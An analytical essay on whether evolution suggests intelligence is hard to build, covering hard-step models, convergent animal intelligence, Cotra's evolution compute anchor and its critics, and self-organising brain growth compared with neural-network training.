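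Something that evolved only once was not necessarily improbable. The first species to succeed may have left no room for others, or other successes may have died out without leaving a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella*, for example, acquired the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium about 100 million years ago. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis in much the same way only once, with a different bacterium, before they recognised this second case. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them. Humans may likewise look unique partly because Neanderthals and other close relatives are extinct, possibly because our ancestors drove them out.

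The rise in oxygen removes much of Carter's coincidence. If the window for large, active land animals opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, we appeared less than a third of the way through it. But this doesn't show that the remaining steps were easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the last two steps were impossible until oxygen levels rose. Faster rates became more probable, but there was still a probability of over 60 per cent that the rates gave intelligence less than one chance in a trillion, largely because the model again allowed such enormous waits. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-step model, and they concede that if the rise in oxygen was itself a lucky event, it would be a geological hard step.

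Most of this dispute matters more for finding aliens than for building AI. Four of the five candidate steps don't involve brains. If Earth was lucky only in those four, the rest of evolution could still have been easy.

### Intelligence on other branches

Clever animals outside the human line are better evidence about brains than our ancestors are. Our ancestors had to take every step that human intelligence requires, or we wouldn't be here. Other animals didn't have to take those steps, so *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same trait, is much less affected by the bias.

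The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and remember what they have learned. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers reported in 2016 that wild crows of her species bend twigs in a similar way, so she may have been adapting a habit rather than inventing a method. Shulman and Bostrom also cite evidence that elephants are comparable to non-human apes in tool use, sense of number and recognising themselves in mirrors.

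Several lineages evolved from nerves like a worm's to abilities like a crow's. We should not expect that if the change required extraordinary luck, so it is strong evidence against the many theories that say intelligence is hard to evolve because this change is so unlikely.

Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 together suggest that birds and mammals evolved similar brain circuits in different ways, using some of the same inherited parts. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared the developing brains of chicks, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals both have circuits in the upper part of the forebrain that process sensory signals in similar stages. But the neurons in those circuits form in different regions and at different times, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues catalogued cell types in the chicken's forebrain.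 Most of the inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, matched types in mammals and reptiles, whereas many of the excitatory neurons had diverged.

One of those inherited parts may have been a lucky accident that we haven't recognized. Shulman and Bostrom compare them with eyes, which evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, all of which the common ancestor already had. Something equally obscure in the ancestral nervous system could have made every later brain possible. Even neurons may have been hard to evolve, since Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems arose only once. But in 2014, Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued from the genome of a comb jelly, a soft-bodied sea animal, that its neurons evolved separately. Biologists still disagree about this. A second origin would be good evidence that neurons are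 not a hard step.

Clever animals may also have shared a lucky environment. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs also allowed larger brains to evolve, it helped the ancestors of elephants as well as ours, which would make elephants weaker evidence. This objection applies less to octopuses because they live in the sea and their history was very different from ours.

None of these animals has human-level intelligence. A crow's brain might be like a chess program, which is excellent at what it does but doesn't lead to anything more general. But the absence of a second species like us doesn't show that the last step was hard, because the first one to develop technology may prevent others from evolving.

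Shulman's slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, from his time at the organisation now called MIRI, list three explanations that fit the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are simple nervous systems. There may be a hard step between animals like crows or chimpanzees and humans. Or the common ancestor may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, and observers can only arise on planets where that happened.

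The third explanation is especially difficult to test because it may involve luck that takes no time. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet with animals, but only one design in a million can evolve into a human brain. Whichever design comes first fills the oceans and leaves no room for a better one. On the rare planets that start with such a design, the dates of later events would look normal. The hard-step calculation detects luck only in how long events take, so it would miss this kind.

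The octopus narrows down what the ancestor's advantage could have been. The ancestor was a worm with no cortex or other large brain structure, so its advantage must have been something small and widely shared, such as how neurons signal, how their connections change with experience, or how genes guide their growth. Artificial networks already do a lot with units much simpler than neurons, but they may still lack whatever made that worm's nervous system so easy to extend. If so, engineers have an advantage over evolution on a planet where that design never arose, because they can study it in living octopuses, crows and humans.

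## How much computation would repeating evolution take?

Even without learning anything from living brains, engineers could in principle repeat the evolution of intelligence by simulating animals that compete and breed until intelligent ones appear. Some forecasters treat the computation this would take as an upper limit on what AGI could need, because natural selection produced intelligence without any understanding of how it works.

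The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was forecasting transformative AI (TAI), meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it. Because nobody knew how much computation was needed, she took six guesses from biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The lowest, about 10²⁷ FLOP, is based on the computation one human brain does in a lifetime. The highest is the *evolution anchor*, the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history, which she gave a weight of 10 per cent.

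### Counting worms

Cotra multiplied three numbers:

1. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. About 10²¹ animals are alive at any moment, nearly all of them tiny.
3. The average one does about as much computation as a nematode, a small worm such as *C. elegans*, which she put at 10⁴ FLOP per second.

10¹⁶ s × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a different total, 10⁴⁵, in his review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He describes the same calculation, including the nematodes, but doesn't show the arithmetic. Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹, so 10⁴⁵ is probably a slip. It happens to match a separate estimate based on the energy that reaches Earth rather than on a count of nematodes.

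Nematodes dominate the sum because there are so many of them. Cotra estimated that a human brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a hundred billion times as much as a nematode's. By that estimate, the brains of seven billion people do 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, nearly as much as those of all nematodes combined. But before farming there were fewer than ten million people, and their brains did about a thousandth as much as the nematodes'.

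Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate in 2012, using insects instead of worms. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly. This is generous, because many small insects have only a few thousand. The total is 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Cotra's worms, with 302 neurons each, have about 3 × 10²³ in total.

Their result looks very different from Cotra's because they stated it as a speed, not a total. They calculated that a computer would have to do between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to run a billion years of evolution in one year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the totals are 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. However, their inputs give a low end of 3 × 10⁴¹, because their least demanding model of a neuron needs about 1 FLOP per second and they assume 10²⁵ neurons running for a billion years. Cotra's figure is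 close to this corrected low end. The remaining ten orders of magnitude (powers of ten) depend on how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

### Do the worms make the figure meaningless?

Critics of the anchor find it absurd for an AGI forecast to depend on worms. Nerve activity in nematodes had very little to do with how humans evolved, and most of the worms counted in the sum were not our ancestors.

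That is a fair objection to using 10⁴¹ as a best guess. There's no reason AGI should need about as much computation as worms happened to do, and a forecaster who gives the anchor 10 per cent weight is treating it partly as a best guess. The objection matters less if 10⁴¹ is used as an upper limit, since leaving the worms out would only lower the total.

It could lower it a great deal. If the ancestral population since the split from chimpanzees averaged 100,000, and each ape is credited with a full human brain, the total for that period is

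10⁵ apes × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 2 × 10¹⁴ s = 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP

This is five million times less than Cotra's figure, but still 40 million times the largest published estimate for an AI training run (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). It covers only the last step, from ape to human.

The full 10⁴¹ is about 200 trillion times the largest training run. Cotra didn't expect anybody to pay for that. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose, she allowed for better methods to cut the requirement by a factor of up to 100,000, for the price of computation to fall by a factor of up to a million, and for one project to spend up to 1 per cent of US GDP. Even then, the evolution anchor alone gave a 50 per cent chance of an affordable transformative system only by about 2090.

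### Is it really an upper limit?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for bounding the date rather than pinpointing it, so it matters whether 10⁴¹ is truly a ceiling. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the published criticisms and how much each would change the estimate. The table combines their list with the reductions in computation that Shulman and Bostrom suggest.

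| Change to the estimate | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁴¹ |
| Add the cost of one simulated environment | still 10⁴¹ |
| Simulate every atom of living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |
| Start from the energy reaching Earth, with a rough allowance for inefficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| Start from the same energy, used as efficiently as a human body or brain | 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Allow for luck | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ |
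| Include the search for suitable brain designs | higher, no figure given |
| Remove natural selection's waste | 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ |

The most obvious omission is the environment. Neurons fire in response to what an animal sees and touches, so a simulation has to compute the surroundings as well as the brains. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this in 2022 and suggested two reference points, the video game Minecraft and the programs that simulate Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated that running the necessary hardware for the whole period would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

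But one copy of Minecraft is a very limited world for 10²¹ animals. If each had its own copy, at 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, and the worlds would take fifty million times as much computation as the brains. A shared world would need far less. If engineers used as much computation for the surroundings as for the brains, every ten-metre square of Earth's surface would get 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second, four times what Minecraft's recommended hardware can do. This would only double the computation needed for the brains alone, though nobody knows whether a world that crude would produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt tried for about fifteen hours to work out how detailed the world would have to be, but gave up.

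Meandering Moose has a more radical complaint. Learning changes a brain, so it makes sense to count the brain's computation when estimating what one lifetime of learning takes. Evolution changes DNA. An animal's neurons affect which DNA survives, but so do its heart, its gut and the weather, and on this view there's no reason to count only the neurons. Counting one operation per atom per second gives a total that Meandering Moose states as 10⁷⁰. The inputs actually multiply to 10⁶⁰, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out:

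10²⁸ atoms per person × 10¹⁰ people × 10⁶ for everything else × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁶⁰

The argument about DNA is right, but the conclusion follows only if engineers would have to simulate everything that affected survival. The simulator in which a four-legged robot learned to walk didn't model the molecules in its legs. A program can also keep a simulated animal alive without simulating its liver.

Erdil tried to avoid these choices by starting from energy. Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year from the Sun, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At the temperature of outer space, that much sunlight could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a year. Erdil then lowered the figure by about eleven orders of magnitude, because Earth is warmer than outer space, an operation needs many erasures, living things are far less efficient than the limit, and most sunlight doesn't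 contribute to evolution. That left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human body or brain and got an estimate slightly below Cotra's.

This makes her figure look more solid, but only as a count of the computation nervous systems did. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so even a perfect energy budget might understate what repeating evolution on a computer would take.

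The total could also be higher if evolution on Earth was lucky, since we would see a successful history even if most planets fail. Erdil thinks this correction is at most six orders of magnitude, even if only one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that spreads through space, as in one of Hanson's scenarios. One reason he gives is that one long search is usually much more productive than many short ones with the same total computation, so engineers would not need to simulate 10²⁰ Earths. He also argues that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter all evolved within the last ten million years, because hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart and the lucky ones would have come earlier.

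### Knowing what to search

A search can't find a design it excludes, however much computation it uses. Jennifer Lin, another reviewer of Cotra's report, points out that repeating evolution would also require a space of possible brain designs to search, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the world. Real brains have tangled feedback connections and change their structure during life, and Lin doesn't think anybody knows how to specify a space that contains all such designs. AutoML-Zero had the same problem on a small scale, because its format excluded some standard techniques.

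Cotra openly assumed something close to the combination claim, with large amounts of computation and data added. She thought researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying, using the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and an amount of computation somewhere between that of a human lifetime and that of evolution. She added that her model would be of little use to anyone who thought this unlikely. The evolution anchor can't be evidence for the combination claim, because the forecast assumes it.

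### What engineers could skip

Except for the energy estimates, these corrections either leave Cotra's figure unchanged or raise it. Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineers could use much less computation than evolution did. Much of natural selection acts on contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always killed their carriers keep recurring. In a dangerous place, an animal may die before a better ability to learn helps it. Engineers could protect their simulated animals and give them gradually harder tests. They might also be able to judge a brain from a few minutes of behaviour instead of a lifetime.

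Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the reduction in computation could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 5 would bring Cotra's figure down to 10³⁶ FLOP, which is two billion times the largest training run. A reduction of 10 would bring it to 10³¹ FLOP, or 20,000 times the largest run. With a reduction of 25, repeating evolution would take 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a graphics card can do in hours or less. No search that people have tried can be that efficient, or somebody would have evolved a human-level mind without intending to.

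Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers evolutionary search so inefficient that he would cut the anchor's weight from 10 per cent to 3. Lowering the weight seems the right kind of response. 10⁴¹ is probably more computation than engineers need if they know how to set up the search, but no one has shown that they do, so the figure is only as reliable a ceiling as that assumption.

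### How the forecast fared

Cotra's forecast, which combined all the anchors, gave a 50 per cent chance that a transformative system would be affordable by about 2052. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040.

In February 2026, Alexander looked for the mistake and found most of it in the growth rates. What matters is *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it. In his account, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. (He gives 3.6 for the measured growth of raw computation as well, so one of the two figures may be a mix-up. A related comparison gives 12-fold growth against an expected 2.5.)

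Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that methods would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and Alexander puts the real figure at 200 per cent. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 network AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, because AGI would need progress on many problems at once and researchers couldn't measure that progress as directly. But halving every 16 months is a gain of only 68 per cent a year, so the forecast would have been much too slow even without her adjustment.

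Growth rates matter so much because the gap is so large, which Alexander puts at about twelve orders of magnitude. Computation growing 3.6-fold a year would close it in 22 years, and growing 10.7-fold a year would close it in 12. At the faster rate, a thousandfold error in the anchor shifts the date by only three years. Alexander found that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours or days, hardly changes the result, so the worms have little effect on the date.

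He also reports that John Crox put measured growth rates from Epoch AI into Davidson's model and got AGI in about 2030. In Crox's calculation, the growth rates moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from his estimate that the systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5 per cent of AI research, which he admitted was hard to support with evidence. The model also predicts the automation of the whole economy, which is more than AGI requires.

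Alexander takes the agreement between 2030 and current expectations as a good sign for the method. The agreement is weak evidence because those expectations are also forecasts, and the dates, unlike the growth rates, have not been tested against events. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is also disputed, with the estimates discussed earlier ranging from 2-fold to 60-fold a year.

Another weakness came to light after the review. Cotra had assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based on how other technologies compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, observed that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. They therefore provide very little evidence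 about the algorithms of 2020.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, calling biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". He sees no causal link between how much computation nature used and how much engineers will need. He argues that engineers' needs depend on what they know, and that they learn it through paradigm changes that nobody can infer from studying animals. Giving enormous amounts of computation to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, would not have turned it into GPT-3. Similarly, nobody could have predicted the first aeroplane by measuring birds.

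The method's record before Cotra gives Yudkowsky some support. In 1988, Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted AGI for 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). But Carl Shulman replied to Yudkowsky that progress in algorithms has itself depended mostly on hardware. If researchers find the best methods for a given amount of computation soon after they can afford it, a forecast based on computation will work even though it leaves out the discoveries. Deep learning, which became practical only with faster computers, fits this fairly well.

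The two sides judged the outcome differently in 2026. Alexander thinks progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected, and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. He credits Yudkowsky for arguing that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed early or because people would invent something better in the meantime. Early success from deep learning now looks likely.

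Critics of the review think this is too kind to Cotra and that reasoning models were just the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent progress therefore came from letting models work for longer on each answer, which Cotra's curves didn't include. Others answered that this source of progress will soon run out, because running a model for long enough costs more than hiring a person.

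One reader suspected that what seemed respectable in 2020 had determined the date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the figure for algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that she'd had little room to do so, since the only other systematic study of algorithmic progress she knew of was older and mostly didn't cover machine learning.

By the test applied earlier to the history of AI, reasoning models recombined known techniques, which favours Alexander's reading. But Yudkowsky was right on a narrower point, because Cotra's method could not have predicted when somebody would make that combination work or how much it would help, even if she had counted the worms perfectly.

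## Does it matter that brains grow themselves?

Cotra's evolution anchor counts the signals that animals' nervous systems have sent. But natural selection passes on genomes, and each brain has to grow from a single fertilised cell. It does so by *self-organisation*, in which ordered structure forms through local interactions, without a plan that lists the final arrangement. Engineers make almost no AI systems this way. They choose a network's size and connections, fill it with random numbers and start training. Some biologists suspect that this method leaves out something intelligence needs.

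### How a brain wires itself

The human cortex begins to form between the eighth and eighteenth weeks of pregnancy, according to *The Triad of Blood–Brain Barrier Integrity*. At first, each progenitor cell divides into two more progenitors. Later divisions also produce neurons, many of which move towards the surface of the brain along elongated cells that act as scaffolding.

Each neuron then grows an axon, the fibre that carries its signals. The axon's tip turns towards some chemicals and away from others. *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Synaptogenesis and Synaptic Refinement* lists four main families of these guidance molecules. A few chemicals can mark many places if their concentrations vary across a region. If an axon can distinguish ten levels of one chemical and ten of another, the two together can mark a hundred positions.

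Axons make more connections than the brain keeps. In the first years of life, over a million new connections form every second (*Econeurobiology and brain development in children*). Three years at that rate would produce about 10¹⁴ connections, roughly the number in an adult brain, though pruning removes many of them. But the number and location of neurons stay the same in most parts of the brain, Sorrells (2024) reports in *Which neurodevelopmental processes continue in humans after birth?*, although some neurons keep migrating into adolescence.

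Which connections survive depends partly on electrical activity, and some of that activity starts before the senses work. A mouse opens its eyes about two weeks after birth. Before then, cells in its retina fire spontaneously, in waves that spread from neighbour to neighbour. These retinal waves reach the midbrain and the visual cortex, as *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* describes. In simplified form, they can help to build a map of the retina like this:

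1. Chemical signals bring axons from the retina to roughly the right area, where they connect to too many cells.
2. A wave makes a patch of neighbouring retinal cells fire together, and their combined signals make a target cell fire.
3. Connections that were active just before the target fired become stronger, and the others on that cell become weaker.
4. After many waves, the target cell has kept its connections from one small patch of the retina and lost the rest.

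Suppose a target cell has six connections from one patch and four from scattered places, and needs five signals at once to fire. A wave of activity across the patch makes the cell fire, which strengthens those six connections. The other four rarely carry signals when the cell fires, so they weaken.

The same competition can separate the two eyes' connections, because waves in one eye rarely coincide with waves in the other. Feller (2009), in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, reports that the connections fail to separate properly when researchers disrupt the waves. In 1978, Martha Constantine-Paton and Margaret Law gave frog embryos a third eye. Where the third eye's axons shared a brain area with those of a normal eye, the two sets formed alternating stripes. A frog's genome can't contain a plan for a third eye, so the stripes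 must have come from rules that work for any two competing inputs.

Activity organises some features of the retina but not others. Mice without the early waves almost lost the retina's selectivity for horizontal motion, while mice without visual experience developed it normally, according to *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity*. The researchers could not find out how the waves had this effect. The retina's sensitivity to the angle of an edge becomes organised without waves or vision (*Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map*).

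Fish and frogs can see while their visual systems are still developing, but mammals and birds develop in a womb or an egg, where they have no images to see. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* speculates that retinal waves evolved as a substitute for those images. If so, the developing eye produces training data for the brain.

### Hiesinger's argument

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, studies how genes encode the wiring of a fly's brain. In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), he argues that AI researchers have neglected growth. The genome encodes a process instead of a wiring list. Each step of growth changes which genes are active, which changes what the next step can be. He calls this *algorithmic growth*, in which information unfolds through time and energy. Nobody can predict the result from the genome without running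 the whole process.

In Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), Hiesinger gives the example of an apple seed. Biologists know the seed will become an apple tree because they have seen other seeds do so. He doubts somebody who had only the DNA, and had never seen a similar plant, could work out what the tree would look like.

His mathematical analogy is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule. Rule 110 works on a row of black and white cells. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black. A black cell turns white if both neighbours are black. All other cells stay as they are. Starting from one black cell, written as 1, the first seven rows are:

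```
      1
     11
    111
   1101
  11111
 110001
1110011
```

Rule 110 takes eight bits to write down, yet its pattern becomes very complicated. Matthew Cook proved that the rule can carry out any computation if the first row is set up suitably, so no method can always tell whether a given pattern will eventually appear. Hiesinger concludes that the only way to find row 1,000 is to let the pattern grow that far.

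The proof is about what happens eventually, for any possible first row, so it doesn't rule out a quicker way to find one particular row. Even without a shortcut, computing row 1,000 from one black cell takes only about half a million cell updates, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. His general point is still plausible, because for many systems nobody knows a faster way to predict the outcome than simulating them.

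The word "information" is more misleading. By the measure used earlier, the length K of the shortest program that produces something, deterministic growth adds hardly any:

K(row n) ≤ K(rule) + K(first row) + K(n) + c

For row one million, K(n) is at most a few dozen bits, and c is a small constant for the program that applies the rule. A very short program therefore generates the row, even though it may look like a million independent choices. Growth itself contributes computation, not information, so if a brain contains much more information than the fertilised egg, the rest must come from chance or from its surroundings.

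Hiesinger says that Rule 110 is "not a good model for brain development at all" and uses it only to show that tiny codes can produce complicated results. That is a good answer to AI researchers who dismiss the genome as too small to matter, but it doesn't show that growth is the only way to get such results. Someone who has seen row 1,000 can copy it without knowing the rule, and a different program might produce something equally useful.

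The compressed networks of Shuvaev and colleagues are an example, since a small network generated their connections without simulating growth. Kenneth Stanley's compositional pattern producing networks, from 2007, also leave out growth. *Evolved Developmental Artificial Neural Networks for Multitasking with Advanced Activity Dependence* (2024) says they have many of the desirable features of growth and need much less computation, but it takes seriously Hiesinger's idea that growing gradually may be crucial.

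His conclusion is also limited to human intelligence. In TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he calls "human-level intelligence" a slightly nonsensical idea and says there are "no shortcuts" to intelligence that is really human. He may be right, but AGI in the sense used here need not have a human's instincts, feelings or childhood.

He went further in the Brain Inspired interview, suggesting that AI might need growth to get beyond single tasks. That now looks wrong, because one language model can translate, write software and solve hard mathematics problems without having been grown. His favourite counterexample, the monarch butterfly, holds up better. It weighs about half a gram and migrates thousands of kilometres without being taught. No robot can find its own food, avoid predators and navigate that far, though the obstacles include batteries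 and wings as well as brains.

### Chance in the wiring

Growth without a detailed plan leaves room for chance. In 2020, Linneweber, Andriatsilavo, Hiesinger and colleagues tested whether chance differences in a fly's wiring affect its behaviour (*A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*).

The researchers put each fly in a bright arena between two black stripes, with water to stop it from reaching either. Flies walk back and forth between the stripes, some in a nearly straight line and others along a wide, meandering path. Each fly kept its own style when tested again over several days. Flies within strains inbred for 20 generations were almost genetically identical, yet they varied as much as ordinary flies. When the researchers bred the straightest walkers with each other and the worst meanderers with each other, the two sets of offspring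 behaved alike, so the differences were not inherited.

Part of the cause was the wiring of a group of visual neurons called the dorsal cluster neurons. Each sends its axon to the opposite side of the brain, where it ends in one of two areas. During development, neighbouring cells inhibit each other, and small random differences determine where each axon ends. The wiring therefore differs greatly between left and right in some flies and is nearly symmetrical in others.

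Among 103 flies, those with more asymmetrical wiring walked straighter. The correlation between asymmetry and meandering was −0.67, so differences in asymmetry accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Linneweber and colleagues found that silencing the neurons eliminated the correlation, and that making the wiring more asymmetrical helped the flies orient better. This is strong evidence that chance in development can shape behaviour, at least for this circuit.

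Most of a fly's brain seems less variable. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that two fly brains largely matched in their numbers of each cell type and their strongest connections. The mushroom body, which flies use to learn and remember smells, varied more. Nobody has traced a human behaviour to chance wiring in this way, but according to TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different*, it is plausible that chance explains some of the differences between identical twins who grow up together.

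Chance also shapes artificial neural networks. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same code on the same data can produce networks with different weights but similar abilities. As with brains, many different arrangements work. A fly that walks unusually straight because of chance differences in its wiring can't pass that wiring on to its offspring, but a company can train twenty networks, keep the best one and copy it exactly.

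### Training unfolds a program too

The best reply to Hiesinger is that training already does much of what he says AI is missing. It turns a short program into a large structure through time and energy, and each step starts from the result of the one before:

growth: next state = F(current state, genome, surroundings)

training: next weights = current weights − η × gradient(current weights, data)

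Nobody could work out the weights of a trained microgpt just by reading its code. They would have to run the training, just as Hiesinger says they would have to run a brain's growth to see the result. A brain uses inherited growth and then experience, while a language model relies mostly on data. A dense network can also imitate pruning, because a connection with a weight of zero has no effect. Hiesinger grants that gradient descent has features of self-organisation.

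In *The Brain That Builds Itself*, a neuroscientist who blogs as universalprior describes a remaining difference between brains and artificial networks. AI developers keep the network separate from the optimiser, the program that changes its weights. In a growing brain, the circuit's own activity determines which synapses survive, and those changes in turn alter its activity. Each neuron can use only signals from its immediate surroundings.

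That difference may not matter much. In *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) propose local rules by which randomly connected model neurons form small circuits that learn. They prove that networks of these circuits approximate a general form of gradient descent, and report that these networks perform as well as backpropagation. This doesn't show that real brains learn this way, but it does show that a system can assemble its own version of gradient descent. If so, engineers who program the method directly can get the same result without the assembly.

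universalprior's own computer model suggests what growth could be good for. Simulated neurons first connect to any partner they find, then lose the synapses that fire out of step with their neighbours, until the pattern settles. Because the process keeps returning to a stable state, it tolerates small disturbances. The blogger guesses that any similar learner with the same sensory input would end up with roughly the same cognitive structure. If that's right, growth is one route to intelligence among several.

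### What each side can do

Growing brains are good at repairing themselves. Hiesinger told Brain Inspired that researchers can kill half the cells in part of a fly's visual system early in development, and the finished system still looks normal. The surviving cells follow their usual rules, but many that would have died in competition with the missing cells now live and fill the space. But an adult human who loses part of the cortex in a stroke doesn't grow it back, although other areas can take over some of its work.

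Software has less need to repair itself than a brain does. If a chip fails, its operator can load the same weights onto another one. Each child has to learn to read separately, whereas a company can train one network and run thousands of copies. Engineers can save a network before an experiment and restart from that point if the experiment goes wrong. They can also edit its weights directly, though they rarely know which ones to change.

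The brain's most important advantage is that it keeps rewiring itself as people learn. People learn new skills for decades without losing most of the old ones. Most AI models stop changing when training ends. If further training damages an old skill, restoring a saved copy recovers that skill but erases whatever the model has learned since the copy was made. Growth therefore seems most likely to help with continual learning.

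### Growing artificial networks

Engineers have tried to grow networks for decades. In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced growing neural cellular automata, which replace a handwritten rule such as Rule 110 with a small neural network. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) describes their design. Each cell in a grid holds 16 numbers, and a network of about 8,000 parameters uses them, along with information from neighbouring cells, to calculate how they should change. Every cell uses the same network, much as every cell in a body carries the same genome.

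Starting from one cell, the grid grows into a chosen picture, such as a lizard. If the researchers repeatedly damage the picture during training, the system learns to regrow missing parts. But this growth still depends on ordinary training, because the growth rule comes from gradient descent, which compares the grown picture with the target and adjusts the shared network.

Early versions were limited to toy problems, according to *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model* (2026), because training had to store every stage of growth and information travelled slowly from cell to cell. Researchers have since tried harder tasks. In *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, Xu and Miikkulainen (2025) used gradient descent to learn rules that transform the coloured grids in a set of reasoning puzzles, and found the approach promising for some of them. *BraiNCA* (2026) trains a network on a simple game about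 landing a spacecraft. Four regions of a 16 × 16 grid each stand for one action in the game, and the network learns from rewards using the rule Williams published in 1992.

Other projects grow the neurons and connections themselves. In one example from *MorphoNAS* (2025), simulated chemicals guide a single progenitor cell to grow into a network of 10 neurons and 36 connections. *Structure as Computation* (2026) takes its growth rules from gene activity in the mouse cortex. One simulated stem cell produced 5,000 cells, but only 85 of them became mature neurons. The resulting network learned quickly when trained by gradient descent to recognise images. To show that growth caused this speed, we would need evidence that randomly wired networks of the same size and density learn more slowly.

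When a network grows from cells that follow the same rule, the cells tend to become alike, and a network of identical neurons can't do much. Ordinary network designs avoid this problem. In *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* (2024), cells had internal labels that they passed on when they divided. In simulated walking tasks, these labels could make the difference between complete failure and success. Letting cells inhibit their neighbours, as in the fly's visual system, also helped keep them different.

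*Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) has the most relevant result for continual learning. Its networks start empty or randomly connected and keep rewiring as they gain experience. Rewiring helped when the rewards changed over time or the task required fast adaptation. This is some evidence, though only from small control tasks, that growth can do more than provide a good starting point.

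None of these systems comes close to a language model's range of abilities. Hiesinger admitted in 2021 that nobody had yet shown a grown network doing something that deep learning couldn't, and these later experiments don't show it either. He also estimated that evolving even a very simple genome, with a few hundred steps of development for every network tested, takes orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary training.

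He compares the field to deep learning before computers were fast enough. The comparison is a fair warning against judging grown networks only by small experiments. But deep learning's supporters could show that performance improved as their networks got larger, and supporters of grown networks still need to show something similar.

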